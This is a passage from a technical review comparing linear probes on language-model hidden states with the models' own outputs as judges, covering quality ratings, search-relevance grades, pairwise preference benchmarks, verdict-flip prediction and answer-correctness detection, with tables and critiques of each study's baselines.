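| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, probed | 52% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 23% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probed | 51% | 78% |

Probing beat prompting in all 120 comparisons across the four small models. This consistency is more convincing than any single score, because the largest test set has only 142 solutions. For fluency, only 17 GSM8K solutions had the lowest rating, so balancing the ratings left 85 solutions, 17 of them for testing. In a test set that small, one solution changes the result by about six points.

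#### Weak baselines

The baselines are less informative than they look. After balancing, 60% of solutions have a rating below 4. A program that always answers "low" gets an F1 of 75% for that label and zero for the other, a weighted average of 45%. RoBERTa scores between 43% and 47% on all 15 high-or-low tests, so it almost certainly learned to give the same answer every time. The fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B also scores about 45% in six of its 15 tests. RoBERTa was the only method that read the text without a judge model's hidden states. Because it failed, the results don't show how well a simple text classifier, such as one using length and word counts, would do.

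The comparison also puts prompting at a disadvantage. The small models' ratings were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and the table doesn't include expected scores. The probes were also trained on balanced data, so they were fitted to the rating frequencies in the test. The prompted models had no information about those frequencies. DeepSeek originally gave 97% of GSM8K solutions the top rating for fluency, but only a fifth of the test solutions had that rating. Some of the gap could therefore come from the decoding rule and the threshold.

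#### What the classifiers learned

Li and colleagues propose that evaluating a text takes much less capacity than generating one. The equal results for probes on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama 3.1 8B fit this hypothesis, but the probes may instead be picking up simple features of the solutions that even the smallest model represents. The best result for classifying logic as high or low on GPQA came from the third layer of Llama 3.2 1B, which is early for a judgement about inference.

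A test of transfer between the two mathematics datasets suggests that the classifiers did not find a general representation of quality, which should have carried over better from one to the other. The researchers trained classifiers for Qwen3-1.7B on one dataset and tested them on the other. The average F1 for high or low quality was about 46%, compared with 80% when training and test data came from the same dataset. On balanced data, a classifier would get about 46% by always answering "low", although the researchers describe the high-or-low classifiers as substantially more robust than those for exact ratings. DeepSeek's ratings were also both the training labels and the reference, so a classifier can score well by learning patterns particular to DeepSeek's ratings.

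Even so, such a classifier can be useful within one dataset. The researchers used the Qwen3-1.7B classifiers to choose solutions for training Llama 2 7B. The resulting models performed about as well as those trained on DeepSeek's choices, and both generally beat models trained on randomly chosen solutions.

### Relevance grades for search results

To evaluate search engines, human assessors grade how relevant a passage is to a query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2026) tests six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on the same task, using 11,386 query–passage pairs from the 2020 TREC Deep Learning competition. It compares the grades the models gave under greedy decoding with those of linear probes on the last prompt token.

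Their procedure avoids several problems of the smaller studies. They keep all passages for a query on the same side of the split and use separate validation queries to choose the layer and the penalty. Choosing the layer with the test labels would have improved most results only slightly.

The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

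A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the four grades, the researchers use a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They also reduce the grades to relevant or irrelevant, counting a passage as relevant at grade 1 or higher in one test and at grade 2 or higher in another.

| Model | Passages given the top grade | All grades: output / probe | Relevant from 1: output / probe | Relevant from 2: output / probe |
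|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 5.7% | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 0.43 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.35 / 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.7% | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9% | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.25 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.0% | 0.24 / 0.39 | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.17 / 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.5% | 0.24 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.33 | 0.18 / 0.24 |

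For Llama, Aya and Gemma, whose grades are much too high overall, the probe does better than the output in all three comparisons. Qwen2.5's grades are distributed much like the human ones, and its output does better than the probe in all three. Results for the other two Qwen models are mixed, and most differences within the Qwen family are no larger than the variation between test folds.

Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that producing a grade may distort a relevance signal that the model holds internally. Their figures allow a rough check of how much damage the distribution of grades does by itself. Aya gives 72.0% of passages a grade of at least 1, while the assessors do so for 31.7%. Even if Aya had ranked every relevant passage above every irrelevant one, it could agree with the assessors on at most 31.7% + 28.0% = 59.7% of passages. Chance agreement is 0.720 × 0.317 + 0.280 × 0.683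 ≈ 0.42, so

highest possible κ ≈ (0.597 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.31

Aya's output has a kappa of 0.24, against this maximum of 0.31, and no judge that assigns grades in these proportions could reach the probe's 0.38. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.25 for Llama and Gemma, and 0.95 for Qwen2.5. Much of the probe's advantage on Aya, Llama and Gemma could therefore come from the threshold for relevance, because the probe learned from the labels how many passages to call relevant. If only Aya's grade 3 counted as relevant, 37% of passages would qualify, close to the 32% in the human labels. Kappa under this rule can't be calculated from the published figures, and without expected scores it is unclear whether the probe would still have any advantage in ranking the passages.

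The threshold still matters when evaluating search engines. The researchers ranked the competition's search systems with each set of grades. For the three generous models, the probes' grades generally gave rankings closer to the official one. The generated grades were sometimes better at identifying the very top systems.

The probes also did poorly on early layers and best on middle to late ones, which makes it less likely that they were only detecting words shared by the query and the passage. On a second collection with seven languages, probes trained in one language kept some accuracy in the others, but were less accurate than probes trained in the language being tested.

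### Combining the layers' ratings

Middle layers can also contribute to a score without a trained probe. *Beyond the Surface* (Lai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents LAGER, a method that combines the rating tokens' logit-lens values across layers and computes an expected score from the combined logits.

In an invented example, the final layer gives ratings 3, 4 and 5 the logits 0, 2 and 0 for both answer A and answer B, so both expected scores are exactly 4. A middle layer gives logits of 0, 1 and 1 for A, and 1, 1 and 0 for B. Averaging the two layers produces 0, 1.5 and 0.5 for A, and 0.5, 1.5 and 0 for B. The expected scores are now about 4.09 and 3.91, so the combination separates answers that the final layer rated equally. Whether this improves a judge depends on whether the middle layers' rankings agree with human preferences more often than they add noise.

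According to Mukherjee and Sitaram, Lai and colleagues tested six models and found that the combination raised the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings of single answers. Their own experiment on single answers found no such improvement. They used two existing benchmarks of text in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha, in which people had graded answers against a rubric. These are the average correlations with the human grades:

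| Benchmark | Judges | Reported score | Best single layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.053 |

The researchers chose the best layer using separate data, and it beat the final layer for 52% of judges on Samiksha and 50% on Pariksha, about what chance would produce. They had predicted this result. They argued that reading hidden states helps mainly when a superficial cue misleads the judge's output, and a judge that sees only one answer cannot prefer it for being longer or coming first.

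The prediction came true, but the test was unlikely to contradict it. The reported scores are unrelated to the human grades, so the experiment doesn't involve judges whose outputs already express everything they know. The judges may be unable to assess these answers, in which case no method of reading their hidden states would find anything. Each benchmark also has only 80 graded items, which gives a single judge's correlation a standard error of about 0.11. Averaging over judges removes only part of that error because they all rate the same items. A probe has at most 80 grades to learn from, and fewer if the researchers hold some back for testing. Showing one answer at a time also doesn't rule out a length bias, since a judge can rate long answers higher without comparing them with others.

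Mukherjee and Sitaram see no contradiction between their results and LAGER's. They name four differences: their experiments use pairs rather than single answers, adversarial rather than ordinary items, a trained probe rather than a fixed combination, and a different target. The first two distinguish LAGER from their main experiments on pairs but cannot explain the rubric result, which also comes from ordinary scoring of single answers. The method of combination might explain it, because LAGER pools several layers while their test picks one. The difference in starting points might also explain it, since a method that refines a judge's ratings needs those ratings to have some relation to quality.

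They add that hidden states should help whenever the error arises at the output stage, such as when rating probabilities are badly calibrated. That would explain Qwen3's failed expected scores and perhaps Aya's inflated grades. It would also mean that probes should gain little where the output works well. Phi-4 is an example. On the human-rated part of BiGGen Bench, its correlation is 0.47 for the expected score and 0.49 for the probe.

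## Benchmark comparisons when two answers are compared

A judge that reads two answers in one prompt rarely calls a tie, but the answers' order and relative length can sway it. Mukherjee and Sitaram found large gains from probes in this format, though they had found none when judges rated single answers. Maiya and colleagues had already shown that a probe can work in this format even without labels.

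### Contrast pairs

Maiya and colleagues build their probe from pairs of prompts that differ in one token. For news summaries, the steps are:

1. Write a prompt with the article, two summaries and a question, such as which summary is more coherent.
2. Append the sentence "Between Choice 1 and Choice 2, the more coherent summary is Choice 1". Make a second copy that ends in "2".
3. Run the model on both copies and keep the hidden state at the last token of each, h₁ and h₂.
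4. Average all the h₁ vectors in the dataset and subtract this average, μ₁, from each of them. Do the same for h₂, with average μ₂.
5. Subtract one centred vector from the other, which gives d = (h₁ − μ₁) − (h₂ − μ₂) for each item.
6. If there are labels, fit a logistic regression to the d vectors. If there are none, find their first principal component, which is the direction along which they vary most, and use each item's position along it as the score.

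Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates: one for the article's topic, one for the token just read, and one for how well the stated verdict fits the model's own assessment. With two invented items, the calculation looks like this:

| | Ends in "1" | Ends in "2" | After centring | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 is better | (7, 3, 1) | (7, −3, −1) | (2.5, 0, 1) and (2.5, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 2) |
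| Choice 2 is better | (2, 3, −1) | (2, −3, 1) | (−2.5, 0, −1) and (−2.5, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −2) |

The subtraction removes the topic, which both copies share. Centring removes the fixed difference between the tokens "1" and "2", leaving only the assessment. If the model leans towards Choice 1 by the same amount on every item, centring removes that too. Centring therefore corrects a threshold offset without labels, provided each choice is better about half the time.

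The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so someone must still make a single decision about which of its two ends means "Choice 1". Maiya and colleagues don't explain how they made this decision. Using the test labels to make it would guarantee an accuracy of at least 50%.

### What the label-free version shows

Some of a supervised probe's accuracy might come from the labels used to train it. The direction of a label-free probe depends only on how the model's hidden states vary, so if that direction agrees with human preferences, the hidden states already reflected those preferences before the probe was fitted.

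Maiya and colleagues tested 15 chat models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. Three of their six main datasets concern the quality of news summaries (NEWSROOM and SummEval) or short stories (HANNA). The other three test common sense: choosing a story's ending (ROCStories), answering questions about time (MCTACO) and ordering events (CaTeRS). The main baseline averages the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" over both orders of the answers. On the text-quality datasets, the researchers also tried direct ratings from 1 to 5 and expected scores.

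The label-free probes agreed with the human labels better than these baselines did for every model except Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the smallest. Within a model family, probing a small model almost always worked better than prompting a much larger one. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with votes from a human panel, both kinds of probe reached an F1 of about 0.8 and beat prompting. The probe needs two runs per item, the same as the order-averaged verdict.

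Because the baselines use probabilities from both orders, coarse decoding and a constant position bias can't explain the gap. But the baseline prompt asks the model to produce a verdict, while the probe reads the model's hidden states on a prompt that already contains one. Maiya and colleagues suggest that their probes may detect whether the model believes what it has just "said", which could differ from what it uses to choose. A closer comparison would ask the model whether a stated verdict is correct and measure the margin between YES and NO.

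The direction of greatest variation also may not represent quality. If the model and the human raters both favour longer answers, a label-free probe could agree with the raters because of length. Prompts can shift the direction too. Maiya and colleagues cite studies in which telling a model to act as a smart professor significantly changed how well such probes worked.

Their transfer test makes a purely superficial explanation less likely. They fitted probes for Llama 3.1 70B on one dataset and tested them on the others, with these F1 scores:

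| Tested on | Label-free, from any other dataset | Supervised, from ROCStories or MCTACO | Supervised, from the remaining datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63–0.65 |
| SummEval | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.66 |
| HANNA | 0.70–0.71 | 0.71 | 0.59–0.67 |
| ROCStories | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.87 |
| MCTACO | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.67–0.79 |
| CaTeRS | 0.78 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.62–0.75 |

The source of a label-free probe makes almost no difference, and most of the directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with each other, ignoring sign. A direction found in news summaries also picks the sensible ending of a story with an F1 of 0.99, which a preference for length or polish seems unlikely to explain.

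Labels from the text-quality datasets make transfer worse. A supervised probe trained on story endings judges NEWSROOM summaries better than one trained on SummEval summaries. One likely reason is that ratings of coherence or empathy are noisy, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit the noise. The lowest scores in the last column may reflect no transfer, since giving the same answer to every pair in a balanced set can produce an F1 of 0.67.

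When training and test data came from the same dataset, probes trained on 5,000 labeled examples generally agreed with the human raters better than the label-free probes did. For the three Gemma 2 models, they also beat full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, on the same examples. The fine-tuned models trained for a single epoch, and Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful.

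They also used LLMBar, whose pairs test whether a judge can tell which answer follows an instruction. Some of its subsets are ordinary, and others are adversarial, meaning that the worse answer looks better. Probes trained only on the ordinary subsets were less accurate on the adversarial ones, but for Llama 3.1 70B, their accuracy fell much less than that of prompting on all but one adversarial subset. These probes never saw adversarial labels, so they couldn't learn a shortcut that works only on adversarial pairs.

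Pairwise tests can make a probe look better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) first reported an accuracy of 84.5% for a linear probe, later corrected to about 61%. The first version also claimed that the model represents preference only as a comparison between two replies, because scoring each reply separately did worse than chance. A linear probe cannot support this claim, because comparing two replies with it is the same as scoring each one separately and subtracting (w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B).

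### Fifty judges on eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran the largest comparison in this format, with 50 judges from 21 model families and two kinds of probe. The layer-readout probe applies the logit lens at every layer and learns one weight per layer for the resulting provisional verdicts. The hidden-state probe compresses the hidden states to 48 numbers and learns a weight for each. Both probes use runs with the two answers shown in each order, train on part of a benchmark, and predict the rest.

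The table gives average accuracy over the 50 judges. "Length alone" is a classifier that sees only the lengths of the answers.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Raw verdict | Order-averaged verdict | Layer-readout probe | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
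| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.577 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.721 |

On adversarial LLMBar, averaging over both orders lowers the judges' accuracy. A verdict that depends only on position is right half of the time, so position bias had pulled the raw accuracy towards 0.5. Averaging removes that bias and gives the judges' preference for longer answers more influence, but the shorter answer is usually better on these pairs. The same judges have a median accuracy of 0.89 on LLMBar's easy pairs. Reversing all the order-averaged verdicts would give an accuracy of only about 0.54, so reversal alone can't explain the probe's 0.846.

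#### Removing surface features

The probe might have learned only that short answers win. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram used linear regression to remove nine surface features, including length, position, lists and bold text, from the hidden states before training. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.846 to 0.686, compared with 0.507 for a probe trained on shuffled labels. It was more accurate than the shuffled-label probe for all 50 judges. On a subset of pairs with balanced lengths, they measured an accuracy of 0.684 for a probe and 0.482 for the order-averaged verdict.

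About half of the probe's advantage over chance therefore depended on the measured surface features. Linear regression removes only the linear effects of length, and a probe could still use unmeasured cues. But the remaining accuracy is well above both chance and the accuracy of the judges' verdicts, which makes adversarial LLMBar the best evidence in the panel that these judges' hidden states hold more information about quality than their verdicts do.

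#### Choosing the baseline

Mukherjee and Sitaram report that the layer-readout probe outperforms the raw verdict by an average of 11.7 points. The order-averaged verdict is a fairer baseline because, like the probe, it uses both orders, and it needs no labels. The probe's average gain over that baseline is 6.9 points, and more than four-fifths of that comes from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. The probe is slightly worse than the order-averaged verdict on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF. The hidden-state probe gains 9.6 points on average, but only 0.3 on JudgeBench, and it loses 2.7 on HH-RLHF.

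A better prompt also closes part of the gap. In a smaller comparison with six judges and four benchmarks, telling the judge to ignore length and position raised average accuracy from 0.568 to 0.617, while the layer-readout probe reached 0.682. The probe beat that prompt by 17 points on LLMBar and RewardBench 2, but trailed the output-only methods by one to five points on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

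The 50 judges are not independent, since six of them are Qwen2.5 models and five are Gemma models. The researchers therefore resampled whole model families instead of single judges to calculate confidence intervals. The average gain over the raw verdict shrank slightly, to 10.8 points (interval 8.9 to 12.7), and it was positive in all 21 families. Only the interval for HH-RLHF included zero. Resampling families doesn't account for the choice of test items, which all the judges share.

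On MT-Bench, the hidden-state probe's accuracy of 75.6% is higher than the 64.6% agreement between two human annotators. This is possible because a single annotator's labels are noisy. If each annotator independently matched a consensus 77% of the time, two of them would agree 65% of the time, and a perfect predictor of the consensus would match one annotator's labels 77% of the time. By this rough estimate, the average judge's probe is almost perfect, which is surprising for a panel with many small models. A random split between training and test data could explain it, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions with many comparisons each. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't say whether they kept each question's comparisons on the same side of the split.

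Probes help weak judges most. With probes instead of verdicts, the mean accuracy of the weakest quarter of the panel rose from 0.50 to 0.65, and the gap between the weakest and strongest quarters narrowed from 17 points to 8. A developer who chose a judge by the accuracy of its probe instead of its verdicts would pick a different judge on seven of the eight benchmarks.

### Length and the size of the gain

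Mukherjee and Sitaram use the length-only classifier's accuracy as a "surface-confound score" to predict where a probe will help. Across the eight benchmarks, this score has a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the layer-readout probe's gain over the raw verdict. The correlation is the same for gains over the order-averaged verdict, a fairer baseline, because those gains rank the benchmarks in the same order. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when they leave out any one benchmark. The judges' average accuracy is a much weaker predictor of the gain, with a correlation of 0.21.

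They attribute both this and the lack of any gain on single answers to surface cues that distort the verdict but not the hidden states. They advise training a probe if the score is above about 0.75, and otherwise averaging over both orders of the answers.

A simpler explanation fits the correlation equally well. Hidden states also encode length, so a probe trained on a benchmark where length predicts the label can use it, and will gain more when length is a better predictor. The length-only classifier's gain over the raw verdict has a correlation of about 0.93 with the surface-confound score, so a probe that used only length would also appear to confirm the theory.

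A classifier that uses only answer length is more accurate than the layer-readout probe on both LLMBar (0.80 versus 0.758) and RewardBench 2 (0.96 versus 0.840), and on RewardBench 2 it also beats the hidden-state probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram argue that such a classifier would be a poor judge because it needs labels from the benchmark and falls to chance where length is uninformative. But their probes need those labels too, and on benchmarks where length is uninformative, the probes also barely improve on the order-averaged verdict.

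The controls for surface features are therefore more informative than the correlation, and their results are less favourable to the probe on RewardBench 2 than on LLMBar. The nine features alone predict RewardBench 2's labels with an accuracy of 0.98. After regression removes these features, the probe scores 8.6 points higher than it does with shuffled labels. That would put its accuracy near 0.59, below the order-averaged verdict's 0.684. This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because the verdict keeps its surface information and the regression also removes any real differences in quality that correlate with length. Still, the large gain on this benchmark is weak evidence for a hidden judgement.

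Transfer between benchmarks also fails. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 29 points of accuracy when applied to RewardBench 2, and probes trained without data from the test benchmark were more accurate than the verdict on only one of the eight benchmarks. Such a large loss could occur if short answers tended to win on one benchmark and long ones on the other. Transfer between judges works a little better. On LLMBar, a probe trained on 49 judges was 7.7 points more accurate than the verdicts of the fiftieth, without using any labels for that judge. On JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, it was slightly less accurate than the verdicts.

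Eight benchmarks is also a small sample. The researchers measured a correlation of 0.95 between the original scores and the gains in a second run, but the second run used the same benchmarks, so it tests whether the measurements are stable, not whether the rule holds on other benchmarks. Counting all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark doesn't help much, because the score still has only eight values. Since no benchmark has a score between 0.62 and 0.77, the threshold could lie anywhere in that range.

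### Probes against other evaluators

*JudgeBreak*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, compares probes on Qwen3-32B with other models: GPT-5.4, prompted without examples, and several reward models, which are language models trained to output a quality score. The benchmark has 95 settings, ranging from creative writing and summarisation to safety, with texts in ten languages. The probes have an average pairwise accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or GPT-5.4 judge.

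The probes were best in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average depends on large wins in some of them. The largest is on creative writing rated by experts, where the probes reach 96% and the reward models 11 to 15%. Most of this 80-point gap arises because the reward models separate the better texts from the worse ones quite well but prefer the worse ones. Reversing their choices would give 85 to 89%, and a handful of labels would be enough to show that they need reversing.

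The probes also had training labels from each setting, which GPT-5.4 did not have. Automatically optimising GPT-5.4's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks, but it still trailed on the hardest creative and specialised ones. Choosing the layer by cross-validation added 8 points on average, as much as the probes' whole lead. Where annotators disagreed about quality, as with creativity in Chatbot Arena, every method peaked at about 57%.

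These results help in choosing the most accurate evaluator for advertising copy or academic reviews, where the probes score 85% and the external judges 57%. They provide little evidence about the probe-output gap, because the verdicts and the hidden states come from different models.

### Abstaining on doubtful verdicts

A judge is more useful if it can pass doubtful cases to a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram compare two measures of confidence for identifying these cases: the distance of the layer-readout probe's prediction from 0.5, and the margin of the judge's own verdict. They rank the pairs by confidence, calculate accuracy as they include more of the less confident pairs, and report the area under the resulting curve, which is in effect the average accuracy over all possible rates of abstention.

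A probe with more accurate predictions will have a larger area even if its confidence is uninformative. Subtracting the accuracy on all pairs, from the earlier table, gives a rough estimate of what the ranking by confidence adds:

| Benchmark | Area: probe | Area: verdict | Added by ranking: probe | Added by ranking: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.822 | 0.431 | +0.064 | −0.025 |
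| RewardBench 2 | 0.921 | 0.744 | +0.081 | +0.060 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.939 | 0.876 | +0.071 | +0.061 |
| MT-Bench | 0.823 | 0.780 | +0.084 | +0.083 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.697 | 0.677 | +0.075 | +0.069 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.671 | 0.667 | +0.048 | +0.051 |
| JudgeBench | 0.555 | 0.567 | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.592 | 0.622 | +0.029 | +0.040 |

On LLMBar, the judges' most confident verdicts are wrong more often than the rest, so abstaining when the margin is small would raise the error rate among the remaining verdicts. On most of the other benchmarks, the margin identifies doubtful cases about as well as the probe does. The probe's larger areas on RewardBench 2 and easy RewardBench come mainly from its higher accuracy.

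Mukherjee and Sitaram also simulated a policy that decides automatically only where accuracy would be at least 90%. It decided all the pairs in RewardBench 2 and 88% of those in easy RewardBench, and passed every pair in the hard, subjective sets to a person.

A verdict that changes with the order of the answers is another sign that the judge is uncertain. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes to predict these flips from a run in only one order. They used 534 JudgeBench pairs and four judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, whose verdicts flipped on 32 to 50% of the pairs. The judge's first verdict was right 47 to 51% of the time on pairs where it flipped, compared with 60 to 69% where it stayed the same. The training labels come from running the judge in both orders, so they need no human work.

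| Judge | Verdicts that flip | AUC: logit margin | AUC: all output features | AUC: probe | AUC: probe on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.518 | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The output features are the judge's stated confidence, its margin, its choice and the difference in length between the answers. The probe beats these features combined by 6 to 11 points of AUC for all four judges. It also works on MT-Bench without retraining, unlike the panel study's probes for human preference, which needed labels from each benchmark.

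JudgeBench is one of the benchmarks where the panel's probes could barely tell which answer was better. Hidden states can therefore indicate that a verdict is fragile even when a probe can't identify the correct one. A developer might judge a pair in the second order only when the probe flags it, but Shaik and colleagues did not test how many runs this would save.

Probes that predict whether a verdict is correct are more demanding to use. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) lists their requirements as access to the judge's middle layers, a set of verdicts with known answers, and possibly a new probe whenever someone retrains or fine-tunes the judge.

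### Labelling preference data

Developers also use judges to produce training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram labelled the same pool of answer pairs three times, using the judge's verdicts, the layer-readout probe and the original human labels. They then trained a small model on each labelled set using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. Finally, they measured how well each model agreed with human labels on new pairs.

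| Benchmark and judge | Trained model | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, Qwen2.5 7B | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2 9B | 1.5B | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5 7B | 3B | 0.923 | 0.934 | 0.963 |

On LLMBar, the judge's verdicts are right only 53% of the time. The smaller model does worse when trained on these verdicts instead of human labels, and training it on the probe's labels recovers about 90% of that loss. The test has only 80 pairs, but the difference is far larger than the sampling error. On RewardBench 2, the improvements are one to three points, and a second run of the last configuration showed no improvement. The largest improvements, almost three points, came with 256 or 512 training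 pairs.

This experiment uses the two benchmarks where answer length best predicts the human label. A model that learned nothing from the probe's labels except to prefer shorter answers could score about 0.80 on LLMBar, roughly what the models trained on those labels achieve. The researchers did not train a model on labels based on length alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from anything other than length.

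## Probes against the model's own statements about whether an answer is correct

Human preferences are a noisy standard, and answer length can often predict them. Factual answers and code allow a firmer test because they can be checked against the record or by running tests. The answer being judged is usually the model's own, so a probe can be compared with several output scores: the probability the model gave its answer, its reply when asked whether the answer is true, and the confidence it states with the answer, such as "90%".

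### From supplied statements to generated answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "True" as the score. They found this score, P(True), fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2023) used contrast pairs instead of labels, the technique that Maiya and colleagues later applied to preferences.

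*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe trained on correct answers and invented wrong ones may learn how likely an answer is instead of whether it is true, because the model usually gives invented answers a low probability. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) also challenges findings that rest on unrealistic synthetic statements. Researchers now mostly use wrong answers that the model itself produced and compare the probe with scores taken from the output.

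### Where in an answer the signal is

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets in their own words. The researchers labelled each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the label from a single hidden state.

The choice of which token to probe made a large difference. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", "Hartford" determines whether the reply is correct, but earlier probes usually read the last token of the reply or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find the exact answer within each reply. The signal was strong at the end of the question, faded as the reply began, peaked at the exact answer and rose again, less strongly, near the end of the reply.

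The table gives AUCs for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The output column shows the best of six scores, including P(True) and the lowest logit among the answer's tokens.

| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe: end of question | Probe: end of reply | Probe: exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Math | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
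| Mistral 7B, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, Math | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B, WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The probe at the exact answer is always best, but its lead ranges from 4 to 33 points. The probe at the end of the reply does worse than the output in two of the six rows, so an experimenter who probed only that token could have concluded that Llama's hidden states hold less information about its arithmetic than its logits do.

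The largest gaps are on WinoBias, which tests whether a model resolves pronouns correctly when the sentence goes against a gender stereotype about an occupation. Models tend to fail on those sentences, so a probe could predict errors by detecting them, without assessing the answer. The probe's AUC of 0.80 to 0.82 at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, fits this explanation.

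#### Transfer to other tasks

If the probes had found a general representation of truth, a probe trained on one dataset should work on the others. Orgad and colleagues test this in Mistral, scoring transfer as the larger of the AUC and 1 − AUC so that a reversed signal counts too. Most of the scores are above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because no score can fall below 0.5. When they compared the transferred probes with the best logit-based method, which needs no training, the probes rarely did better. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as two tests of factual recall or two of common sense. They conclude that models represent several task-specific kinds of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

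Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *From Signals to Transfer*, a broader comparison of 19 kinds of features on seven datasets. When training and test data came from the same dataset, linear probes on raw hidden states were hard to beat, and they reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 labelled answers. Their advantage shrank on other datasets, especially on other types of task. Some features built from output probabilities, or from how much the internal states vary, kept more of their accuracy. Larger nonlinear probes generally transferred worse than linear ones.

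#### Right answers among wrong ones

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model can encode the right answer while generating a wrong one. They drew 30 replies to each question and used the probe to select one, which raised accuracy on all three datasets they tested. The gain was 30 to 40 points for some groups of TriviaQA questions, such as those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

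In those groups, the effect looks larger than it is because the researchers sorted questions by what the 30 replies contained. When one wrong answer dominates, greedy decoding and majority voting fail almost by definition, so any selector that sometimes departs from the most common reply will look good. The gain was minimal on questions that the model mostly answered correctly.

Errors are easier to detect from a model's hidden states when its guesses vary than when it repeats the same mistake. A probe's AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions to which a model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions to which the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

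### Knowledge as ranking

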